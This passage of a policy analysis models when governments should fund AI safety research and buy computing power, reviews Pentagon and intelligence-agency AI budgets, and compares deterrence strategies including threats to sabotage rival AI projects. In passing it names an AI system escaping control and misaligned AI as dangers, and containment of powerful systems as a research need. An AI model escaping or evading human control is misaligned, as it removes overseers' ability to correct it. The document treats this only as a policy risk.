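If AI can do most safety research in a few years, money spent then may achieve far more than money spent now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, but that figure covers all of the company's research, and the gain for safety work alone could be larger or smaller.

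*Risk Ceilings* tests how much a rise in productivity changes the best time for a 12-month pause devoted largely to safety research. It also varies how much early knowledge remains useful for the final models.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
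| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only if research becomes much more productive and early findings also go out of date, and even then by just three percentage points. A monthly cap may also rule out a late start, since research done in month 14 cannot undo a breach in month 13. In *Frontier Compute*, raising safety research's share relative to customers' share over time could make sense only if the research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the 18 months.

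There are other reasons for caution. The AI systems that speed up safety research will probably speed up capability research too, so the productive period may be short. Researchers would also be relying on systems whose safety is in doubt, and would need people who can tell good work from bad. Those people would most likely have to learn by working on today's models.

### How productive later research has to be

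Suppose a ministry can spend $1 billion on safety research either now or in five years. Under the equal mixture of forecasts, there is a 36 percent chance that the danger comes first, in which case the later spending does nothing. If research done later is *k* times as productive, waiting has 0.64*k* times the expected benefit of spending now, so it is better only if *k* is more than about 1.56.

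A dollar spent now helps in every case. A dollar spent later helps in 64 percent of cases, so to do as much good on average it has to be 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as productive. With an early chance of *p*, waiting wins when:

*k* > 1/(1 − *p*)

The forecast with the 24-year median implies a 13 percent chance of an early danger, and a ministry that accepts this forecast should wait if *k* is above 1.15. If it accepts the forecast with the 4-year median instead, it should wait only if *k* is above 2.38.

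Other considerations can raise or lower the 1.56 threshold. If the government saves 4 percent interest a year by waiting, later research needs to be only 1.28 times as productive as today's. If half of today's findings will be useless in five years, the threshold falls from 1.56 to 1.06. But if today's spending also trains people, and so does 50 percent more good in the later period, the threshold rises to 2.06. A foundation earning 20 percent a year could wait even if later research were less productive than today's, which is one reason for a government to be careful about copying a philanthropist's spending schedule.

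The first projects usually achieve more than the last, but these thresholds are calculated as if every dollar were equally useful. Suppose the danger would do $100 billion of damage and each $1 billion of research at today's productivity halves whatever damage remains. The table shows the expected damage, ignoring interest.

| *k* | Spend everything now | Half now, half later | Spend everything later | Best share to hold back |
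|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50bn | $57bn | $68bn | 0% |
| 2 | $50bn | $48bn | $52bn | 42% |
| 3 | $50bn | $41bn | $44bn | 61% |
| 5 | $50bn | $33bn | $38bn | 57% |
| 10 | $50bn | $27bn | $36bn | 40% |

Holding back some money is worthwhile once *k* passes 1.56, and spending everything later beats spending everything now once *k* passes 2.2. But with a 36 percent chance of an early danger, spending half now and half later beats holding back all of it, however productive later research becomes. The best share to hold back never rises above about 62 percent, and it falls when *k* is very high because a small sum then provides most of the benefit.

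Holding back the whole budget can be the best plan only if the chance of an early danger is below about 21 percent. At 13 percent, it is best when *k* is between roughly 1.4 and 4.6. A ministry could therefore reasonably wait, but only if it is confident that the danger will come late and that the gain from AI tools will be moderate.

If *k* is 2, the ministry should spend about $580 million now and $420 million later. The early money would go first to recruiting and training testers, developing ways to contain powerful systems, and measuring how much safety research reduces risk. The ministry could also run the same safety tasks every six months, with and without the newest AI tools, to get its own estimate of *k*. The later money would go to testing particular models and to computing power for running AI researchers, because both would be out of date if the ministry bought them now. To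 keep that $420 million available, the legislature would have to grant it for several years at once and let the ministry spend it early if the danger came sooner than expected.

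## Deciding when to buy AI capability

Computers lose their value faster than the research done on them. A ministry that buys computing power a year early pays more for it and has to replace it sooner, but one that buys late may find that suppliers have sold everything they can make. The best time to buy also differs across the parts of a computing centre, because chips age within a few years while land and power lines last for decades.

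### What ages and what takes time

Technology companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Chips usually become outdated well before they break. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that AI chips deliver about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, the same computing costs 23 percent less after one year and 41 percent less after two.

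Construction times vary widely. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had built a large computing centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. A new site more often takes one to three years, and getting power can take longer than constructing the building. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power plants completed in 2023 typically began operating almost five years after their developers requested a grid connection. A computing centre that needs a new power plant may have to wait as long.

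The table gives rough planning figures, which a ministry should replace with suppliers' own quotes.

| Purchase | How long it stays useful | How long it takes to obtain | When to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Two or three years near the front, five or six in all | Months, or over a year in a shortage | When the building is nearly ready |
| Data-centre building | 20 years or more, with new cooling | One to three years | Early |
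| Power supply | Decades | Months if the grid has room, five years or more if not | At once |
| Secure site | Decades, if it keeps passing inspections | Up to a year or more on top of ordinary building | At once |
| Trained staff | As long as they stay and keep practising | One to three years, including security clearance | At once |
| Access contracts | One to three years | Weeks to months | In short terms, renewed often |

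Ordering chips at the same time as the site that will house them is expensive. Suppose the site takes three years to build and the chips take one year to arrive. If the ministry orders both on the first day, $1 billion of chips will sit in storage for two years. By then, the same computing power would cost about $590 million.

### The value of waiting

Falling prices are only one reason to wait. Suppose a cluster (a large group of chips that work together) costs $1 billion and has little resale value. Over its life, it will be worth $1.8 billion to the country if government agencies adopt AI and $600 million if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected benefit is $1.2 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test supports buying the cluster today for an expected gain of $200 million.

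In a year, the ministry will know whether the agencies are using AI. If it waits, it can choose to buy the cluster only if they are, which gives it an $800 million gain half the time, or $400 million on average. If it buys today, the expected benefit exceeds the cost by only $200 million. The ministry should therefore buy now only if having the cluster a year earlier is worth at least another $200 million.

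Waiting is valuable in this example because the purchase is hard to undo. If the ministry could resell an unwanted cluster for the full $1 billion, buying today would also gain $400 million on average, and it would have no reason to wait. Chips in an ordinary data centre come closer to this case, at least during a shortage, because the owner can sell or rent them out. Chips inside a hardened military site are much harder to sell or rent out.

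Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general rule in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a project costs *I* and its value *V* moves up and down unpredictably, the investor should wait until *V* reaches:

*V*\* = *I* × *β*/(*β* − 1)

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures the typical yearly swing in *V*, and *δ* is the yearly benefit that the investor misses by waiting, as a share of *V*. If *r* and *δ* are both 4 percent and *σ* is 20 percent, *β* is 2 and the project has to be worth twice its cost. If *σ* is 40 percent instead, the project has to be worth 3.7 times its cost. If *δ* is 20 percent and *σ* is again 20 percent, the threshold is only 1.12 times the cost. A ministry with urgent work for a cluster therefore has much less reason to wait than one buying it in case a use turns up.

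### Better algorithms and cheap copies

The cost of a given AI ability falls much faster than the cost of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a sixth each year. With cheaper chips as well, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13 million to train next year.

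This is a strong reason to wait if the ministry wants a fixed ability, such as translating intercepted messages to a certain standard. The reason is weaker if the ministry wants as much ability as it can get, because better algorithms also run on the chips it already owns.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the same trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The cluster would cost $500 million at an illustrative $50,000 a chip, including networking and housing, which is about 1 percent of what the Trump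 administration requested for AI infrastructure.

The size of a state's largest cluster may therefore be a poor guide to the models it can train. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a government that wants to invent new methods needs far more chips than the final training run uses. A government that plans to use other people's models mainly needs enough chips to run them.

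Rivals can also copy a leader through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, telling senators in May 2026 that China was copying American models this way "for a fraction of the price". He put the American lead at six to 12 months.

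Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 billion to copy nine months later. The country that develops it first pays an extra $9 billion for a nine-month lead, or $1 billion a month. That might be worthwhile for a model that finds flaws in the country's own power grid before attackers do, but is unlikely to be for one that processes pension claims. Michael also warned that copiers remove safeguards, so a government that pays to develop a dangerous ability first may cause a rival to get it sooner.

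*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, leaves open how much of the market will go to "good enough" AI that many companies can supply. If that share is large, most ministries will be able to buy what they need cheaply. They would still need computers to run it on, so the copying of AI models is a better reason to delay training a national model than to delay securing computing power.

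### Queues, power and practice

The case for buying now depends mostly on supply. Memory-chip prices are rising so steeply that a ministry waiting for cheaper computers may end up paying more. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. Later buyers have to compete for the rest.

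A ministry can sometimes pay a deposit to reserve a delivery date for a cluster before committing to buy it and, if the supplier agrees, choose the chip model later. If the deposit is $50 million on a $1 billion order, the ministry would lose at most 5 percent of the price by cancelling.

Power connections are worth starting early because they take a long time to obtain and their value depends little on how AI develops. They remain useful whichever chips turn out best, and if the government decides against a computing centre, it may be able to sell the site and its connection to a private company.

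People also learn some skills only by using AI systems. Engineers learn to keep thousands of chips working together by doing it, and officials have to try AI on different tasks to find out which ones it does reliably. This is a good reason to start now on a small scale. By renting a system for $20 million, a ministry would probably learn much of what it needs to know before it spends $1 billion.

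### The Pentagon's AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's 2027 plan would buy fast-ageing and long-lasting assets together. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The money would pay for a central core for training models, regional centres beside military commands at home and abroad, and computers in containers for use in the field. Contractors would own and run some of the capacity.

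The largest part appears to be the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal initiative. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the initiative would build hardened data centres at several sites, all approved for highly classified intelligence, and at the same time buy the first chips and supercomputers for them.

Accounts of the budget differ on what the $29.5 billion covers. *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, assigns all of it to supercomputers and chips, and lists another $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. DefenseScoop quotes budget language that includes construction in the AI Arsenal, which is probably the safer reading. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*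 adds that the $4.2 billion line received no money in the previous two years.

The department argues mainly on grounds of efficiency. It says that buying scattered clusters of chips as needs arise is "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable", and that central ownership would increase the government's buying power. This is a reasonable case for pooling computers, but it does not explain why the government should buy so many in one year. The department cites "accelerating mission demands" as the reason for urgency, but does not show how much harm a year's delay would do.

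Suppose $20 billion of the AI Arsenal money is for chips and the buildings take two years to finish. If prices keep falling at their usual rate, the Pentagon could buy 69 percent more computing for the same money by waiting until the buildings are ready. It would lose some of that gain if the shortage continued, but it could start on the power supply and the secure buildings either way.

The request also treats a recurring cost as a single purchase. The acting comptroller called the items in this part of the budget "kind of a one-time plus up", according to the Congressional Research Service. Replacing $20 billion of chips every five years would cost an average of $4 billion a year at today's prices, before electricity and staff. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, says the military pays for most of its commands' AI software from operating accounts that the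 Iran war has drained. Lackey's company sells such software, but it is plausible that the Pentagon could own new computers and lack the money to use them.

By early December 2026, Congress had not funded the plan, which depended entirely on reconciliation. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reported on November 18 that the Senate majority leader was unsure Republicans had the votes. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that on December 5 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation was no longer the path for next year and spoke of "different vehicles". *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was still asking that day for the full $1.5 trillion budget, partly to fund AI.

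MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as modernisation priorities in the Senate's regular bill, but not AI computing. Data centres proposed for military bases may also face delays. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House defence bill requires scrutiny of these projects.

### Chips for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have a stronger claim to urgency, because they already have work their computers cannot handle. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *New York Times* report that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy them advanced chips. According to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, which summarises the same reporting, a chip shortage was limiting how much the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could test or use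 the newest models on classified networks. These networks cannot connect to the public internet, so the agencies cannot send the work to an ordinary commercial data centre.

The plan centres on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need large amounts of electricity and liquid cooling. Even if Congress had approved the money immediately, Amazon and other suppliers would have needed a long time to build classified sites that could house the chips. Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* reports that the agencies had previously invested too little in such sites. Most of the delay therefore came from buildings and power, which the government could have prepared before it knew which chips it would want.

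The shortage also weakened the government's position with suppliers. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the White House let the NSA keep using Mythos, one of the company's advanced models. The Next Web attributes that decision to the lack of chips for running such models on classified networks. Mythos works better on the newest chips but can run on older ones, so an ageing cluster may still be worth keeping.

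When the plan became public in May, Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion, and the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get computing capacity sooner. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had approved the full sum, though secret budgets make this hard to confirm. The stopgap funding law makes a large new purchase less likely.

### A cluster now or next year

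A ministry can compare the saving from waiting with the risk of being without the equipment. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion today and $750 million in a year. If a certain danger arrives while the ministry has no cluster, it does an extra $2 billion of damage. Waiting saves $250 million, so the break-even chance that the ministry needs the cluster within the year is:

*q* = saving/loss = $250 million/$2 billion = 12.5 percent

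If the chance is higher than that, the ministry should buy now.

Waiting also brings the risk that the ministry tries to buy next year and finds no supply. Let *s* be the chance that a shortage delays delivery by another year. The ministry then faces a second year without protection. If the danger is as likely in that year as in the first, given that it has not yet arrived, buying now is better when:

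*q* × loss × [1 + *s*(1 − *q*)] > saving

The table shows the break-even value of *q*, assuming that a shortage keeps the price at $750 million.

| Chance of no supply next year | Loss of $1bn | Loss of $2bn | Loss of $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 20.9% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 17.7% | 8.6% | 3.4% |

The equal mixture of constant-hazard forecasts gives a 9.4 percent chance of arrival in the first year. At that chance, and with a loss of $2 billion if it happens, a ministry should wait if the chance of a shortage is 25 percent but buy now if it is 50 percent. If the hazard in each forecast starts near zero and rises, the chance of arrival in the first year is only about 2 percent, and the ministry should wait in both cases. A shortage that pushed the price above $1 billion would reverse the advice to wait, because waiting would then save nothing.

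The calculation assumes that the cluster works as soon as the ministry buys it. If it takes two years to install, ordering today instead of next year adds protection only in the third year. Under the constant-hazard mixture, the danger has about a 7 percent chance of arriving that year. With a $2 billion loss, the ministry should then wait even if the chance of a shortage is 50 percent. A ministry that already has a powered, secure building gets more protection from the same chips because it can use them within months.

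### Own, rent or reserve

Owning computing equipment gives a government the most control, but the equipment loses value every year. If the government rents instead, the cloud company takes on that risk and charges for it. American agencies already run most of their classified models through Amazon's cloud, and in 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion plan to expand its services for the US government. That is more than the Pentagon's entire infrastructure request, though Amazon will presumably recover the money through its prices.

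Renting makes a ministry dependent on a few suppliers. CNAS finds meaningful concentration in both infrastructure and models, and warns that a provider that becomes too big to fail could erode the government's power to protect national security. A ministry can reduce the risk by keeping contracts short and making sure its software runs on at least two companies' systems.

Reserved access is a contract that lets the government take over a set amount of computing in an emergency. OpenAI argues for something similar in a letter on "strategic compute", comparing it to America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The company warns that delays can leave defenders still preparing for the last jump in AI ability when the next one arrives. OpenAI would benefit from such a programme. The comparison with oil also has limits, because oil keeps for decades underground, whereas $1 billion of chips stored for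 five years would provide computing that new ones could supply for about $270 million. A reserve should therefore consist of rights to use machines that the supplier keeps up to date and that other customers use in the meantime.

Suppose that owning a cluster costs $250 million a year, including power, staff and replacement, while renting an equivalent one costs $400 million a year. A ministry that would use the cluster more than 62.5 percent of the time should own it. Suppose the ministry could also reserve a rental cluster for $40 million a year, plus the normal rent when it uses it. With a 9.4 percent annual chance of a crisis that needs three months of computing, the reservation would cost about $49 million a year on average.

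If going without computing in that crisis would cost $5 billion, the reserve is still cheaper than owning as long as the supplier has at least a 56 percent chance of delivering. That threshold is harder to meet in a crisis, when suppliers are most likely to fail. A cyberattack could disable the cloud company, or every customer could ask for extra computing on the same day. Ordinary commercial chips would also be useless for secret work unless the supplier had already installed them at a classified site.

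A contract to reserve computing capacity should give the government priority over other customers, name the sites, and set a penalty for late delivery. A ministry could own a small cluster for its most secret work, rent machines for daily use, and reserve the rest. It should also call on the reserve without notice at least once a year and time how long the supplier takes to hand over the machines.

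## Funding defence uses and keeping deterrence credible

Computing power helps deter an attack only if it supports forces that a rival expects to survive and work. Nuclear strategists have studied this requirement longest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nikita Lalwani calls a "secure second strike" the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. A country has this capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack and stay usable throughout a crisis to do unacceptable damage in return, and that matters much more than how many warheads it has.

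The same reasoning applies to forces that depend on AI. Suppose a country could do $100 billion of damage to an attacker in retaliation. The attacker thinks that 80 percent of the retaliating force would survive, that its software has a 50 percent chance of working, and that the government has an 80 percent chance of ordering its use. The expected cost of attacking is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 billion, or $32 billion, so an attacker who hopes to gain $40 billion will go ahead. If tests and exercises convince the attacker that the software has an 80 percent chance of working, the expected cost rises to $51 billion, which is more than the attacker hopes to gain. Without the tests and exercises, the country would need 60 percent more weapons to get the same effect.

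For each purchase, a ministry can ask which of these numbers it would change. Spare control centres and backup communications help forces survive. Tests and trained crews make those forces more likely to work, and public exercises give a rival reason to believe that they will. A record benchmark score, or a warehouse of drones that no unit has trained with, mostly adds to a sense of being ahead.

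Some capabilities are hard to show to a rival. If a government demonstrates a cyber weapon, for example, the rival can repair the flaw the weapon exploits. Grid operators reveal much less when they practise restoring power within hours, so a country may find it easier to make its defences credible than its threats.

An AI system that could find a rival's hidden missiles and submarines would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the rival saw this threat, it might build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. The country that built the system would then have spent money without becoming safer.

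### Why two rivals might sabotage each other

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The table uses invented payoffs to show how this can happen, with the American gain first in each cell and the Chinese gain second.

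| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gains more by sabotaging whether China cooperates (5 instead of 4) or sabotages (2 instead of 0). China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and get half of what each would have got if both had cooperated.

In many games, repetition makes cooperation easier because each side can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Here a cheat gains 1 point at once and loses 2 points in every later round. The threat is enough to prevent cheating if the chance *w* of another round satisfies:

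*w* ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3

Root finds that repetition makes the AGI rivalry worse. The rivalry also becomes less stable when Root adds the option of a pre-emptive strike or "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. The invented payoffs suggest one reason repetition might not help. If sabotaging a trusting rival brings a decisive weapon worth 20 points instead of 5, the chance of another round must be at least 16/18, or 89 percent, for cooperation to last, and such a weapon also makes another round less likely.

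Cooperation becomes possible again when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. Suppose each country that chooses sabotage creates a danger that takes *L* points from both countries. In the table's game, sabotage is still the better choice if *L* is below 1. If *L* is between 1 and 2, each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If *L* is above 2, cooperating is better whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms shows a similar pattern.

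The game leaves out a lot, including the private firms that do most of the racing, and nobody has measured its payoffs. The two governments also don't appear to be playing it yet. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither seems to think it is close to a decisive strategic defeat. The model is more useful for asking how spending could change the payoffs. Joint research on a danger that both countries fear could make cooperation more attractive, while a visible programme to build a decisive weapon would make it less attractive.

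### Threatening a rival's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The methods range from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would disable a rival's project as soon as it seemed an imminent threat. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

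Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are practical today. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and produce so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Most AI labs protect their information poorly, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

The best-known critics are Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Mazarr summarises their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence first could also prevent an attack.

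They also argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country, because it loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs $50 billion and would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. A country that risks only the $50 billion will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of stopping the project. If sabotage would also cause $500 billion in other losses, such as from a break in trade, a chance of about 63 percent is enough to deter it. Harsher penalties make the threat more effective, but they also make a mistake more damaging.

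Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even when it fails to stop a project, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research. They also say the instability comes from the race to superintelligence, so states would be tempted to attack one another's projects whether or not anyone adopted their plan. They want governments to agree on steps short of war, discuss which activities would provoke an attack, and inspect one another's data centres.

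Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human help, as the missing threshold. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, enough time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the gap could be days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

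A rival would also struggle to detect recursive self-improvement in advance. Outsiders know what share of Anthropic's research Claude leads only because the company published an estimate, and a secret government project would not publish one.

### Preparing to withstand an attack

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, also helped write the AGI Rideout strategy. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines. A country whose missiles are hidden at sea has less reason to fire them first in a crisis. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working through a conflict and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress.

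Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", assumes that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and that discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. No country would therefore suddenly become able to disarm another. Mazarr instead expects a series of smaller dangers, such as a lethal pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes control. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from the other great power, and bombing its data centres would not prevent such attacks.

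Under this plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also invest heavily in intelligence, avoid falling decisively behind in AI, and above all make society more resilient. Mazarr argues that the plan to threaten sabotage reverses the logic of the Cold War, when neither side could win by striking first because the other could always retaliate.

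Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such promises would reassure anyone. They point out that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough but sees them as a base for further agreements.

The deeper disagreement is about how fast the transition would be. If AI research becomes fully automated, one country might pull far ahead before others could respond, and the gradual transition Mazarr describes would not happen. Even Erdil's estimate of a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 justifies a ministry preparing for a sudden jump, but not assuming one will happen.

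Sarah Kreps argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make the rivalry more stable. A shorter race would leave less time for a misjudged attack, but also less time to build defences.

Protecting AI projects could alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic, and they would treat a rival's heavy protection, combined with a refusal to be inspected, as evidence of hostile intent. Their warning predates the Rideout paper, but it is a serious objection to any plan that relies on hardened data centres. However, a country that can survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. The rival's reaction probably depends on what the country protects. Backup generators for hospitals would not threaten anyone, but a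 secret underground centre for training AI could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

### What to fund first

The strategies would lead a treasury to different first purchases.

| Strategy | Fund first | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Intelligence on rival projects, sabotage tools, inspection methods | Heavy protection that looks like a bid for dominance |
| AGI Rideout | Backup AI infrastructure, counters to AI-enabled forces | An all-out race to AGI |
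| Resilient Equilibrium | Infrastructure protection, cyber security, disaster recovery | Preparations to attack a rival's AI projects |

Each strategy depends on knowing what rivals can do, so a government that has not yet chosen one can sensibly fund intelligence gathering first. Protecting power and water supplies is nearly as safe a choice. Sabotage tools can wait until the government has decided it would be willing to use them.

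The Pentagon's plan for hardened AI data centres suits the Rideout strategy but could weaken a system of mutual sabotage, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Congress has been more willing to fund counters to AI-enabled weapons. MeriTalk reports that the Senate's 2027 bill contains $2 billion for a counter-drone task force and that the House bill contains $1.4 billion.

Most countries could not credibly threaten to disable a superpower's AI projects, but they can still protect their own infrastructure. Countries that host large data centres owned by American or Chinese companies may need to, because a sabotage campaign could target those sites.

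### A dollar on attack, defence or resilience

An invented example shows how a rival's response can reverse the ranking of three purchases. Attack means weapons that could hit the rival, defence means systems that stop incoming attacks, and resilience means being able to carry on after an attack succeeds. Suppose the rival spends *m* dollars in response to each dollar the ministry spends, and each of the rival's dollars cancels the benefit of one of the ministry's. If a dollar prevents *b* dollars of expected damage before the response, it prevents this much afterwards:

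*b* × (1 − *m*)

The benefits last five years and are the same each year. The table shows the result if the rival's response takes effect at once, after two years or after three.

| One more dollar on | *b* | *m* | Response at once | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | $4.00 | 0.9 | $0.40 | $1.84 | $2.56 |
| Defence | $3.00 | 0.5 | $1.50 | $2.10 | $2.40 |
| Resilience | $2.00 | 0.1 | $1.80 | $1.88 | $1.92 |

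Resilience is the best use of the dollar if the rival responds within about 14 months, defence is best if the response takes between about 14 months and about two years and seven months, and attack is best if the response takes longer or never comes. If the rival responds at once, attack prevents less damage than it costs.

In this example, resilience is the better choice if rivals can respond to AI-enabled weapons within 12 months, the upper end of Emil Michael's estimate of the American lead in AI. But fielding a weapon takes longer than copying a model, so rivals could take longer to respond to drones than to software.

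Prices can make the response even stronger. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in March that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. China could therefore match the number of drones America buys for 4 to 20 cents on the dollar. These ratios overstate China's advantage in a war, because a drone's usefulness also depends on its quality and its operators. But the United States would probably do badly in a contest over numbers alone.

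The ranking also depends on how the rival sees each purchase. If it sees protected AI data centres as a bid for dominance and immediately spends 60 cents in response to each dollar spent on them, each of those dollars prevents only $0.80 of damage. Money for hospitals and power grids is less likely to provoke such a response.

The table applies to one more dollar spent by a country that already has some means of retaliating. A country with none might gain far more from its first dollar spent on attack, because a rival that faced no threat of punishment could keep attacking until it succeeded.

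### The request for autonomous weapons

The Trump administration wanted to spend far more on drones in 2027, mostly through a small office called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the request for the group at $54.6 billion, 242 times its 2026 budget of $225.9 million. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

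In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, calls DAWG "a pathfinder". Its staff work with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them. That experience would help DAWG choose what to buy, but testing is a much smaller job than supplying the armed forces with tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

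The group took over Replicator, a struggling programme that the Pentagon had announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones as a counter to China. By 2025 members of Congress were criticising its slow progress, and it had neither steady funding nor a permanent home, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon dissolved it late that year. A larger budget could have solved the funding problem for one year, but it would not have made the funding steady.

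About 98 percent of the new request ($53.6 billion) depended on the reconciliation bill, which Congress never passed. The House spending bill gives the group $1 billion and the Senate version adds $3 billion. Congress is still offering rapid growth, since even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

The group could do better after the new Congress takes over in January. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* reports, citing a person familiar with the planning, that Democrats want to fund genuine modernisation needs while keeping the defence budget around $1 trillion. Under that budget, drones would have to compete with ships and aircraft for money. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* quotes Michael as saying that without the extra money "we just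 won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". The department might then choose cheap autonomous weapons over more sophisticated ones.

### Rules and tests

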